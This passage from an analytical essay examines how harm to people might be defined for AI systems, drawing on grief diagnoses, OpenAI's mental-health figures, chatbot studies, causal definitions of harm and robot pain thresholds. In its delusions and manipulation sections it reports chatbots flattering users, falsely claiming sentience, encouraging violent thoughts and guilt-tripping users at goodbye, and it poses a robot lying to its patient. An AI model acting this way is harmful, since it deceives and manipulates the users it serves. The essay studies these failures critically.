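Bereaved people often can't sleep, eat or take an interest in anything, and these are also symptoms of depression. Under the DSM's fourth edition, a patient had major depression if she had at least five of nine symptoms for two weeks, with significant distress or impairment. *Perception of depressive symptoms by the Sardinian public* explains that the circumstances made no difference to the diagnosis, with one exception. Under what psychiatrists called the bereavement exclusion, someone whose symptoms followed a death did not receive the diagnosis for the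 first two months unless she had certain severe symptoms or marked impairment.

Wakefield and the sociologist Allan Horwitz think the exclusion was right but much too narrow. In *The Loss of Sadness* (2007), they argue that sadness is a natural response to loss, and that it becomes a disorder only when the mechanism behind it fails. A checklist of symptoms can't show whether that mechanism has failed or is responding normally to a divorce or a redundancy. They conclude that psychiatrists had been diagnosing ordinary sadness as depression.

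The group revising the manual noticed the same inconsistency and drew the opposite conclusion. Psychiatric News' *APA Responds to N.Y. Times Article on Proposed DSM Change* (2012) reported the group's view that nearly all depression follows some adverse event, so it made little sense to single out grief. The group also said that depression after a death had the same symptoms as other depression and responded to the same treatment. Lamb, Pies and Zisook (2010) had reviewed the studies and found that the best data did not support the exclusion. Wakefield and the psychiatrist Michael First disagreed after reanalysing studies that supposedly supported dropping it. The fifth edition dropped the exclusion in 2013, over the objections of Allen Frances, who had led work on the fourth.

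The point about treatment is weaker than it looks, because two conditions can feel the same and respond to the same drug even though only one involves a dysfunction. An epidural, for example, relieves the pain of a healthy labour, but labour isn't a disease. Wakefield's position also has an awkward consequence. A mourner whose mind is working as it should may need help as badly as anyone with depression, and if doctors treat only disorders, a more accurate definition of disorder may lead them to turn more of these people away.

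Psychiatrists have since added a diagnosis for grief itself. Prolonged grief disorder entered the World Health Organization's classification, the ICD-11, in 2018 and a revision of the DSM in 2022. Both require intense longing for the dead person or preoccupation with them, along with other symptoms and trouble in daily life. *Prolonged grief disorder in ICD-11 and DSM-5-TR* (Eisma, 2023) compares the two definitions. The ICD-11 requires at least six months to have passed since the death, and the DSM requires at least twelve for adults.

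A woman whose husband died eight months ago longs for him every day, feels numb and hasn't been able to go back to work. A doctor who follows the ICD-11 may diagnose a disorder now, but one who follows the DSM must wait until a year after the death. Both must also ask whether her grief exceeds what her culture or religion expects. If it would be unremarkable in the village where she grew up but excessive in the city where she lives now, the diagnosis depends on which community her doctor compares her with.

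The DSM says that every mental disorder reflects a dysfunction, so a dysfunction should separate this woman's grief from ordinary grief. Eisma finds little evidence of one. Statistical studies suggest that severe grief differs from normal grief only in degree. Unusually severe grief doesn't by itself show a dysfunction, even if a researcher classifies everyone more than two standard deviations above the average as ill. Experts also disagree about what normal grief is.

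Pathological grief is common after some of the worst losses. Eisma cites a meta-analysis that estimated its rate after unnatural deaths, such as accidents and killings, at 49 per cent. In a Swedish sample, about a third of parents who had lost a child to cancer probably had prolonged grief disorder. If half of the people in a situation react in a certain way, it seems odd to say that their minds have failed.

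It isn't necessarily wrong, though. Carol's gut also reacted typically, whether fasting or poisoned, and Thorell told the two reactions apart with a list of how a healthy organ would behave in every situation. For a mind, the list would have to include how long a healthy parent grieves for a murdered child. Nobody has such a list, and a survey of bereaved parents couldn't supply one, because it wouldn't show whether parents who are still grieving after three years are healthy, like the fasting gut, or harmed, like the poisoned one.

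Eisma also points out that in many countries insurers pay for therapy only if the patient has a diagnosis, so a psychiatrist who refuses to call grief an illness may leave a desperate person without care. An AI system doesn't have to follow insurers' rules, so it can offer the widow help because she is suffering, without first deciding whether she is ill.

### Hurting a healthy mind

The man with the mending hip has grown fond of his care robot, which goes back to the leasing company at the end of the month. If he spends several weeks in tears afterward, he won't have prolonged grief disorder, since both definitions require the death of a person. His capacity for attachment has worked as it normally does with a companion who talks to him every day and remembers his stories, so by the standard of normal function, the robot has not harmed him.

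That is hard to accept. On Harman's account, pain is a harm whatever causes it, so the robot has harmed the man even though his mind is healthy, which is a more natural conclusion. The company could have prevented much of his pain by making the robot less affectionate or by warning him about the lease from the start.

But a developer can't just define harm as distress instead of dysfunction. If the man's daughter really has died, somebody has to tell him, and the true news will hurt him as much as the false news would. The novelist who asked a chatbot for blunt criticism may be miserable for a week after getting it. A chatbot that never upset anyone would have to hide bad news and praise bad novels, and the studies of delusions show that this is dangerous in other ways.

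The man's grief, lost sleep and trembling hands could be the same whether the robot's report of his daughter's death is true or a lie. The difference is whether the robot had a good reason to cause them, and no theory of mental function specifies what counts as a good reason. Perhaps a developer could treat both reports as harms and say that only the true report is justified, as Harman does with surgery. But the robot would still need another standard to tell which harms are justified.

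### What do the chatbot companies count?

The best-known figures on users' mental health come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates how many of ChatGPT's weekly users show three kinds of warning sign.

| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Per million users |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 700 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,500 |
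| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,500 |

The categories overlap, since one person can show several signs. The estimates also don't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, because people with psychosis would use it even if it were harmless.

The signs are so rare that detecting them is difficult. If a share $p$ of users really have a condition, the system catches a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of everyone else, then the share it flags is

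$$ps + (1-p)f$$

Suppose a hypothetical system catches 90 per cent of real cases of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 4 in 10,000 other people. If 300 users in a million have either condition, it flags 270 of them and about 400 people who have neither. That is about 670 users, or roughly 0.07 per cent, and most of them are well. OpenAI makes the same general point and says that its estimates may change considerably as its methods improve.

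The three figures measure different things. Psychosis is as close to a clear mental dysfunction as psychiatry has, because a person who hears voices that aren't there has lost some ability to perceive what is real. Suicidal planning is a sign of danger, and usually of terrible distress, whether or not any mental mechanism has failed. A man with a painful terminal illness, for example, might plan his death lucidly. OpenAI is right to count him because his life is at stake, even if his mind is working normally.

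The figure for emotional attachment depends most on a view of how people should live. OpenAI is concerned about users who seem attached only to the model and neglect other people, their duties or their own welfare because of it. To apply this, someone has to decide how much social life a person ought to have. In OpenAI's sample conversation, a user says he prefers talking to AI, and the model replies that he deserves connection with other people too. Most people would probably agree, but this is advice about how to live, and someone content with little human contact could reject it without being wrong about biology.

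OpenAI also asked psychiatrists and psychologists to judge whether the model's replies in such conversations were desirable, and they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. This suggests that training a model on expert opinion won't remove disagreement about the right response. The figures don't show how often clinicians would agree that a user was ill, because they were judging what a chatbot should say. In a later update, OpenAI described work on recognising risks that become clear only over many messages. It limited this work for the time being to self-harm and harm to others, which few people would dispute are harms.

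### Loneliness, dependence and word games

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. OpenAI staff were among the researchers. The team tracked four outcomes:

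| Outcome | What the scale covers | What a bad score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | Feeling alone and isolated | Distress |
| Socialisation | Contact with family and friends | A way of life that many people think worse |
| Emotional dependence | Distress at being apart from the chatbot, and a sense of needing it | Distress, and a need that the researchers consider unhealthy |
| Problematic use | Excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences | Perhaps a dysfunction of self-control, though "excessive" is a judgement |

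Loneliness is distressing, but it isn't usually a dysfunction. It may even be useful, as hunger is, if it leads people to look for company. A woman who feels lonely because she has just moved to a new city is probably functioning normally.

On average, participants became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and also socialised slightly less. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the season might explain both changes. Participants who talked to ChatGPT longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable than those who talked less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, and those whose month was going badly may have turned to the chatbot more, so this result can't show that talking longer caused these outcomes.

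The random assignment gives better evidence. People assigned to discuss personal topics finished slightly lonelier than those who talked about whatever they liked, but also slightly less dependent on the chatbot. Both effects were small and faded with heavier use. A developer choosing between the two designs would have to decide whether the difference in loneliness or in dependence matters more. A measure of mental function would not help, because nobody measured a dysfunction in either group.

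The trial is also too small to provide evidence about the rarest harms. At OpenAI's rate of 0.07 per cent, on average fewer than one of the 981 participants would show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week.

Research on companion chatbots, which play the part of a friend or partner, raises a similar question about values. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained companionship with AI predicts lower well-being, through less contact with people. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a three-week trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Yet hardly anyone worries about people getting into the habit of playing word games. If people worry more about the companion, it must be because they think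 habitually confiding in a machine is worse for someone's life. They may be right, but findings about how strong the habit is don't show that they are.

### Delusions

Delusions look like the best case for a standard of normal function. The DSM defines them as fixed beliefs that people don't give up despite conflicting evidence, and a mind that can't revise its beliefs seems to have lost an ability it should have.

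*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined the conversations of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contained 391,562 messages, an average of more than 20,000 per person. The researchers, who included a psychiatrist, drew partly on clinical questionnaires to write 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, then had a language model apply the codes to the messages.

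They found delusional thinking in 15.5 per cent of the users' messages. Chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages, and more than 80 per cent of chatbot messages showed signs of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged the thoughts in a third of cases. One user came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees had to die, and killed himself while messaging the chatbot.

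We can see that something terrible happened to that man without a theory of function. The study can't show how common such cases are, because Moore and colleagues sought out people who had been harmed and left out logs without signs of delusion. They mention other researchers who searched psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whom a chatbot may have harmed, which suggests that the problem extends beyond people who volunteer their logs.

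The codes also cover more than dysfunction. Some record romantic interest in the chatbot or friendly feelings towards it, and Moore and colleagues say that their codes are not unique to delusional conversations. They chose the codes partly for how concerning the behaviour was. Applying the codes also takes judgement. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement was 0.613 among the researchers and 0.566 between the researchers and the language model.

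A deeper difficulty is telling whether the fault lies in the person's mind or in the information he was given. Suppose a man believes he has made a discovery in physics and asks a chatbot to check it. Over three months, the chatbot tells him hundreds of times that he is a genius. He has no training in physics, and the chatbot has been right about his taxes and his car. His belief is false and grand, but a healthy mind trusts a source that has been reliable. He was misinformed if he drops the idea as soon as a physicist explains the error, but he may well have a delusion if he decides that the physicist is part of a conspiracy. Up to that point, his messages to the chatbot could have been the same in either case.

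A developer who waited for proof of dysfunction would let the chatbot go on flattering both users. It makes more sense to measure the flattery. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes this approach by testing chatbots for behaviour linked to delusions. Such a test can find the problem without a diagnosis, before the user becomes ill.

### Manipulation needs a working mind

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six major companion apps, five of which used emotional manipulation when people said goodbye. They appealed to guilt (a chatbot might say it will be lonely without the user) or to the fear of missing out, or had the character act as if it were holding the user back by the arm. These tactics significantly increased engagement in a sample of the general population.

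These tactics work on people whose minds function normally. A woman keeps talking to the app until one in the morning because she has normal sympathy and a normal reluctance to walk out on someone who seems hurt. If she couldn't feel guilt, she would close the app and go to bed. A system that checked her for dysfunction would find none, and it could manipulate her more easily than someone whose sympathy was impaired.

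On Boorse's theory, a part is healthy if it is ready to do its job in the usual circumstances. A deceived person's mind meets this test, just as a compass next to a magnet points the wrong way without being broken. Griffiths and Matthewson likewise distinguish an organism that malfunctions from one that responds properly to misleading signs. A naturalist might answer that the mind's job is to form true beliefs, so deceiving someone makes part of the mind fail. But if deception counted as dysfunction, the standard would also classify every successful surprise party as harm to the guest of honour.

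Manipulation can eventually cause dysfunction that the standard would count, such as clinical depression. But many victims never become ill. Suppose a chatbot invents evidence that a user's husband is having an affair, because it has learned that unhappily married people chat more. She leaves him and recovers, and after a year she is as healthy as before, but she has lost her marriage because of the invented evidence.

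The standard does worse still with lies that improve people's health. The man with the hip keeps skipping his exercises, so his robot falsely tells him that his grandson cried on hearing about it. Ashamed, the man does his exercises every morning and walks a month earlier than he would have. Judged by his functioning, the lie only helped him, and a robot that learned from its patients' recovery would learn to tell more such lies.

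Some philosophers would say that the robot wronged him without harming him. Others would call the lie a harm. Shiffrin might do so if it clashed severely enough with his will, and McLeod and colleagues could appeal to their clause about the informed exercise of moral powers. A developer can forbid the lie without settling that question, under "do no harm" or under a separate rule against deceiving people. Both rules would forbid it because people should be able to make up their own minds with true information, and his faster recovery is no evidence that the robot respected that.

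## How does a normal baseline enter a formal definition of harm?

In 2022, two groups of researchers published definitions of harm that a machine could in principle compute. Both compare what happened to a person against a baseline that somebody has to supply, and that baseline could be normal functioning.

Both also rely on causal models. A causal model consists of variables, such as whether the man with the mending hip takes a painkiller and how much his hip hurts, and equations for how some variables depend on others. To find out what would have happened without the painkiller, we set the painkiller variable to "no", keep the other equations and recalculate. The man's medical records aren't enough to work this out, because they show only what happened with the painkiller.

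### A default level of well-being

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, add two things to a causal model. Each outcome gets a utility $u$, a number from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. There is also a default utility $d$, the level below which an outcome can count as harm. An action (or any other event) $x$ that leads to outcome $o$ harms a person if it meets two conditions:

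- **H1:** $u(o) < d$. The person ends up below the default.
- **H2:** There is an alternative $x'$ and an outcome $o'$ such that $x$ rather than $x'$ causes $o$ rather than $o'$, and $u(o) < u(o')$. Something else could have happened that would have been better for the person.

H1 separates harming people from failing to benefit them. Suppose Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so H2 holds. But he had no reason to expect them, so Beckers and colleagues set the default at not having clubs, and H1 fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received new clubs every season, the default might include clubs, in which case Batman would have harmed him.

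The word "causes" in H2 needs its own definition, because a bad outcome might have happened even without the event. Beckers and colleagues require that the event and the outcome both happened, and that the cause has no superfluous parts. They also require that replacing the event with the alternative would have changed the outcome, but they allow some other facts to be held fixed. In an example from Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits his body. Without the heart attack, the cannonball would have killed him. But it did not in fact kill him, and if we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives. So the heart attack caused his death and harmed him. The same reasoning shows that Jim harms the man whose arm he breaks, even though Joe was about to tear it off.

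Holding facts fixed can make an action look worse than it was, so there is an optional third condition for what Beckers and colleagues call strict harm:

- **H3:** $u(o) \le u(o'')$, where $o''$ is the outcome that really would have followed from $x'$.

They apply the definition to a self-driving car that is about to hit a stationary vehicle. The car steers into a fence, which injures its driver, Bob, and leaves him with a utility of 0.5. Hitting the vehicle would have left him at 0, and avoiding any crash would have left him at 1. If we hold fixed that he did not hit the vehicle, Bob would have been unhurt had the car not steered into the fence. With a default of 1, the car therefore harmed him. But it did not strictly harm him, because if it had done nothing, he would have hit the vehicle and been worse off. Bob objects that the car could have alerted him and he would have steered clear.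 If the model includes that option, the car did strictly harm him. The verdict therefore depends on which alternatives the model includes as well as on the default.

### A default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. With either treatment, 80 per cent survive. Richens and colleagues say that doctors prefer the first, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

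To capture this preference they compare an action $a$ with a default action $\bar a$. If the action led to outcome $y$ in circumstances $x$, and we can list the possible outcomes, the harm is

$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\, \max\{0,\ U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $y^*$ is an outcome that the default action might have had for the same person. The formula takes how much better that outcome would have been, or zero if it would not have been better, and weights this by the outcome's probability given what actually happened. If the default is no treatment, the treatment that kills a fifth of its patients has an expected harm of 0.1, because half of the people it kills would have lived without it. The other treatment has an expected harm of zero.

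An AI system can then maximise the expected value of

$$V = U - \lambda h$$

where $\lambda$ is its aversion to harm. If $\lambda$ is zero, the system just maximises expected utility and is indifferent between the two treatments. With a larger $\lambda$ it gives up some benefit to avoid harm. Richens and colleagues also proved that penalising bad outcomes is not a reliable substitute. Under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, there is some change in the environment after which the objective favours needlessly harmful actions, even if the system retrains.

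They tried their method on aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a dose-response model that other researchers had fitted to data from randomised trials. Utility was the reduction in symptoms, and the default action was to give no drug. The dose with the best average effect was 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda$ at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. Near the top of the range, small gains in effect come with large increases in harm. Lowering the dose could cut expected harm by 90 per cent while reducing the drug's effect by only 2 per cent, or halve expected harm while reducing the effect by 0.2 per cent.

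In these figures, "harm" means only that a patient's symptoms end up worse than they would have been without the drug. Side effects don't count because they are not in the utility function. Whether a dose counts as harmful also depends on the default it is compared with. For a patient who has done well on 19 mg for years, the natural default is her present dose, and by that standard reducing it might harm her.

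Each group has criticised the other's definition. In the journal version of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2024) describe a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the default action is to follow the guidelines, the doctor took the default action and so did no harm, but that conclusion is clearly wrong. Richens and colleagues answer that the question here is about the medicine itself, so we should compare it with no treatment.

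Beckers and colleagues give a counterexample to their own definition. An officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and a sniper then shoots the soldier dead. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier, so the officer could not have saved him. But the definition lets us hold fixed that the other sniper did not fire. The rescue would then have worked, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. H3 doesn't rule this out, because the soldier dies either way. Setting the default as low as death would clear the officer, but it would also clear the sniper. This seems to be a problem with the definition that a better choice of default won't solve.

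### One patient, three baselines

Beckers and colleagues also define how large a harm is. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, take either the default or the alternative outcome, whichever is lower, and subtract the utility of what actually happened:

$$\text{harm} = \max\{0,\ \min(d, u(o')) - u(o)\}$$

If there are several alternatives, the definition uses the one that gives the largest harm. In one example, the customary tip on a \$100 bill is \$20, and a tip's utility is its size in dollars divided by 100. A diner who has only \$5 in cash leaves \$1. She harms the waiter by 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04, not by 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19, because she could not have left \$20.

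An invented patient, a woman of 58, has had a lung disease for many years. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (full health), healthy women her age are at 0.90 and she is usually at 0.60, though finding such numbers for real people is a separate problem. She catches a chest infection, and an AI system plans her recovery. It prescribes tablets and breathing exercises by video, and she ends up at 0.55. Patients like her usually get tablets alone, which would have left her at 0.50. The system could also have booked a course at a clinic, which would have brought her to 0.75.

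| Default | Value | Is 0.55 below it? | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species norm | 0.90 | Yes | min(0.90, 0.75) − 0.55 = 0.20 |
| Her own usual level | 0.60 | Yes | min(0.60, 0.75) − 0.55 = 0.05 |
| Customary care | 0.50 | No | 0 |

The facts, the alternatives and the utilities are the same in every row. Depending on the default, the system has harmed her substantially, slightly or not at all.

With the species norm as the default, the system harms this patient whenever it does less than the best it can. Nothing it could do would bring her to 0.90, so any default of 0.75 or more would give the same answer. If the system leaves a healthy neighbour at 0.93 when it could have brought him to 0.97, it has not harmed him, because he is still above the norm. This default therefore keeps the distinction between harming people and failing to benefit them for healthy people, but not for anyone who can't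 reach the norm.

That may be welcome in medicine, since sick people have the stronger claim to help. It is less welcome for the Deaf teacher considering a cochlear implant, because an assistant whose utility scale measured hearing would again push her towards the operation.

Using the patient's own usual level as the default avoids this, but that level includes the effects of her past care. If she is at 0.60 because she had poor treatment for years, a system that keeps her there never counts as harming her. Her usual level can also change, since after a year at 0.55 she may have got used to it, and the next system to treat her would start from a lower default. Using customary care as the default sets an even weaker standard wherever that care is bad.

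People far above the norm have the opposite problem. If the default is the species norm, H1 fails for the woman whose remarkable memory declines to a typical level. Beckers and colleagues could raise her default, but the baseline would then be her own usual level rather than the species norm.

The formula of Richens and colleagues gives a harm of zero for the patient with lung disease if the default action is tablets alone, and 0.20 if it is the clinic. The formula cannot use her usual level (0.60) or the species norm (0.90) as a baseline, because none of the available actions leads to either. A default action has to be something the system could have done, or at least something the model includes. Normal functioning can therefore be a default utility for everybody, but it can be the result of a default action only for people whom some action would bring to the norm.

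### Who chooses the default?

Beckers and colleagues "do not give a general recipe" for finding a good default, because many factors can go into one. They regard this as an advantage, because it lets people state exactly what they disagree about. Suppose software that reads brain scans is more accurate overall than human doctors, but overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. His family compares his death with what would have happened if a person had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, and that the fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Custom can also set the default, so a diner who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one.

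The 2024 version adds the case of Veronica, who breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a river. If the default is that Betty is safe and unhurt, Veronica harmed her if she could have rescued her without breaking her arm, but if the default is that Betty drowns, Veronica did not harm her. Beckers and colleagues find the drowning default quite defensible, and add that they know of no discussion of what makes a default value reasonable.

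They do treat normal health as a possible default, remarking in the same version that the default for a patient, "as for all people", is to be alive and healthy. A surgeon who can give a dying patient only a temporary reprieve still does not harm him, because no alternative would have been better and H2 fails.

*Quantifying Harm* compares a medicine that keeps a patient stable at 0.5 with an operation that kills her with probability $p$, which is less than one half, and otherwise restores her to full health, valued at 1. If she finds any departure from normal health unacceptable, the paper sets the default at 1, and the operation causes less expected harm. The paper gives the expected harms as 0.5 for the medicine and $p$ for the operation. Its formula actually gives $0.5(1-p)$ and $0.5p$, since a treatment harms nobody who would have done worse with the other one, but the ranking is the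 same. If she has taken the medicine for some time and is used to it, the paper sets the default at 0.5, and the medicine causes no harm. In both versions the default depends on what the patient will accept and not on a biological norm, even when it equals full health.

Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default action to whoever uses the formula. They compare this to measuring the effect of a treatment, which always requires choosing what to compare the treatment with. In their view, the way people ask about harm usually implies the comparison. Someone who asks whether a drug is harmful has in mind patients who don't take it, while someone who asks whether a negligent doctor harmed a patient has in mind standard care. Beckers and colleagues object that a default has little point if any action can be one. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to a default utility that can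 take any value.

An open default may not matter much in court, where lawyers can argue about it after the event, but the system that treats the woman with lung disease needs a number before it acts. Neither formula supplies one, so the formulas neither support nor refute the claim that facts alone fix the target. If someone found a value-neutral measure of normal functioning, a designer could enter it as $d$, but the formula would give her no reason to prefer it to the patient's usual level.

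### What later researchers have done with the baseline

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend the approach to systems that make a series of decisions. They subtract a penalty from each outcome in proportion to the share of similar people who would have done better under a reference action. In their invented example, four patients each face a choice between surgery and medication on two occasions. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but half of the time it leaves a patient worse off than medication would have. Surgery on just the first occasion gives 29 and halves the rate of harm. The user can specify the reference action in advance or take it from an existing policy, so the choice of baseline remains open.

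They also have to assume how closely a patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. No data can reveal this, because each patient's outcome is observed under only one treatment. They recommend trying a range of values for the strength of this relationship.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, argue that comparisons with customary care can lead doctors in a circle. Their example uses invented figures for latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill. Without treatment, a sixth of patients die within a year and the rest still have the latent infection. Strong antibiotics cure half, with side effects, and leave the other half with extensively resistant tuberculosis. Weak antibiotics cure a sixth without side effects and leave the rest with a less resistant form, which is still worse than the latent infection.

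Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever it helps at least as many patients as it harms, compared with the current standard. Strong antibiotics harm at most half of the patients compared with no treatment, so the hospital adopts them. Weak antibiotics harm at most half compared with strong ones, so it switches again. The weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment would, but the hospital accepts them because its baseline has moved from no treatment to strong antibiotics.

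The example measures harm by how many patients do worse, regardless of how much worse. Richens and colleagues include the size of each loss, and a hospital that used their objective for every switch could never lower its patients' expected utility. Sawant and Stensrud would go further and stop comparing what would have happened to each patient under different treatments. They prefer to define a treatment as harmful if its average utility is lower than that of standard care. This definition ranks treatments consistently, but it can't distinguish the treatment that cures 60 per cent from the one that kills 20 per cent, because the same number of patients survive. The baseline also loses most of its importance, because it affects which treatments we call harmful but not which one has the highest average utility.

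*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) uses both kinds of definition to study how much harm an AI system expects from a decision, given its internal model of the world. It again measures the harm against a baseline decision. Researchers who want AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees have adopted a simplified version of H1 and H2, in which the default is the utility that is expected or normal in the situation. The definition would be part of a safety specification, and a verifier would use a model of the world to check the system's plans against it. The researchers call this only a starting point and admit that it would be hard to cover people's utilities and an action's later effects in a realistic model. "Normal" here means what people would expect in the situation, which could be any of the three baselines for the woman with lung disease.

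### Small risks

An AI system rarely knows what its action will lead to, so the obvious measure to use is expected harm, which is the sum of the harm in each possible situation multiplied by its probability. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues think that this sometimes gives unreasonable answers. In their example, driving at the speed limit carries a one-in-a-million risk of a fatal crash per trip, and driving at 80 per cent of the limit halves the risk. A quick, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slow, safe one 0.9, and death minus a million. Minimising expected harm favours the slower car, but the example supposes that most people want the faster one, even after hearing the figures.

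They therefore apply a weighting function $w$ to the probabilities:

$$\text{weighted harm} = \sum_{c} w(P(c)) \times \text{harm in situation } c$$

If $w$ turns a probability of one in two million into zero, the calculation favors the faster car. In other cases people give small risks too much weight, as many Americans did when they drove instead of flying after the September 2001 attacks. Beckers and colleagues suggest that people tend to discount the risks of things they do every day and exaggerate unfamiliar ones. They also suggest that this may be partly reasonable, because people accept greater risks from activities that belong to a normal life. So the calculation includes a second kind of normality, which depends on what people are used to and not on how well their organs work.

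The weighting may describe how individuals feel about a single trip, but it is dangerous in a system that makes the same decision many times. On the figures above, 100 million trips would kill about 100 people at the speed limit and about 50 at the slower speed. A manufacturer that rounded the risk down to zero would leave 50 deaths out of its calculation. Beckers and colleagues accept that policymakers have to weigh how people actually treat small risks against how they should.

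### Adding up harm to many people

The simplest way to measure the harm an action does to many people is to add up the harm to each of them. Beckers and colleagues use the case of Billy, a healthy man who walks past a hospital where five patients will die without new organs. Maximising utility seems to favour killing him to save the five. They argue that if the default is that everybody continues in their current state of health, taking Billy's organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

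That works only if a patient's current state includes dying of the disease. If the default for everyone is instead to be alive and healthy, as Beckers and colleagues say elsewhere, then the five patients end up below the default, and an alternative would have saved them. Since Beckers and colleagues allow omissions to be causes, the hospital harms five people by leaving Billy alone and only one by killing him. This brings back the conclusion that the default was supposed to avoid.

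They also protect Billy with a fairness rule. Designers list in advance the groups that should not bear too much of the harm, which can be very small or even single people. If the average harm in a listed group exceeds the population average by more than a margin $\beta$, the designers add a penalty $\alpha$ to the total. With a large enough $\alpha$, a system will choose a policy that singles out a group only if every other policy does so too.

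The rule also applies to less dramatic cases. A policy that causes one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 seems worse if all the victims are poor African-Americans than if they were chosen at random, although the total harm is the same. The formula also leaves open the list of groups, the margin and the penalty.

Whether the penalty applies can depend on the default. Suppose the AI system that treated the woman with lung disease serves 100,000 people, 2,000 of whom have her condition. It leaves all 2,000 at 0.55 when the clinic would have brought them to 0.75, and it harms nobody else. The designers have listed these patients as a group to protect and set $\beta$ at 0.1. With the species norm as the default, the average harm is 0.20 in the group and 0.004 in the population, so the penalty applies. With the patients' own usual level as the default, the averages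 are 0.05 and 0.001. The difference is below $\beta$, so the penalty does not apply. With customary care as the default, the system has harmed nobody, so again there is no penalty.

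## Can lost functioning be measured without asking what people value?

The formal definitions of harm assume that someone can put a number on how well a person is. In the example of the woman with lung disease, that number, 0.60, was invented. Two groups of researchers have had to produce real numbers, and both did it by asking people questions. Engineers who needed to know how hard a robot may press on a worker asked, "Does it hurt yet?" Epidemiologists who wanted to add up the health that the world's population loses to disease and injury asked, "Who is healthier?", which is much harder to answer without relying on values.

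### How hard may a robot press?

Factories used to keep industrial robots behind fences, but collaborative robots work next to people and will occasionally trap someone's hand. An international standard therefore limits the force and pressure of such contacts for each region of the body. The Robot Report notes that these limits used to be in a separate document, ISO/TS 15066, which the revised ISO 10218 has absorbed. According to the safety firm IBF Solutions, the 2025 version limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces.

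The pain measurements behind the limits come from the University of Mainz. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014, *Kollaborierende Roboter*) found no systematic, standardised measurements of how much pressure hurts in different parts of the body, so they made their own. They recruited 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, 40 of them metalworkers. A machine pressed a square probe with rounded corners, about 1.9 square centimetres, against up to 29 places on each volunteer's body, three times each. The force rose by 5 newtons per second at most places (one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple) and by 2 at the temple and two other delicate places. The volunteer operated a switch to withdraw the probe as soon as the pressure became barely noticeable pain.

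The team left out the eyes and larynx because testing them could be dangerous, and women's breasts because they are especially sensitive. They also left out the feet, since workers wear safety shoes. The results for two of the places they did test were:

| Measurement | Most sensitive tenth feel pain by | Half feel pain by | Nine-tenths feel pain by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle, force | 9 N | 15 N | 26 N |
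| Chewing muscle, peak pressure | 34 N/cm² | 66 N/cm² | 182 N/cm² |
| Index fingertip, force | 35 N | 58 N | 102 N |
| Index fingertip, peak pressure | 84 N/cm² | 185 N/cm² | 341 N/cm² |

Peak pressure was much higher than average pressure because the probe's edges and corners carried most of the force. Spread evenly over the probe, 58 newtons would be only about 31 newtons per square centimetre. After hearing the early results, some companies replaced the sharp edges on their robots' tools with rounded ones, an improvement they could recognise without a theory of harm.

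The force thresholds were reliable. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the averages over all the places scored 0.95 when two examiners tested the same people and 0.92 when one examiner tested them twice, though scores for single places varied more. In 12,047 measurements, the probe caused 16 small bruises, none of them in the first round.

### What the probe can't decide

A volunteer who feels pain when a probe presses into his cheek has nerves that are working properly, so the pain threshold doesn't measure lost functioning. It is safely below the point at which a healthy person gets injured, and somebody had to decide to set the limit there.

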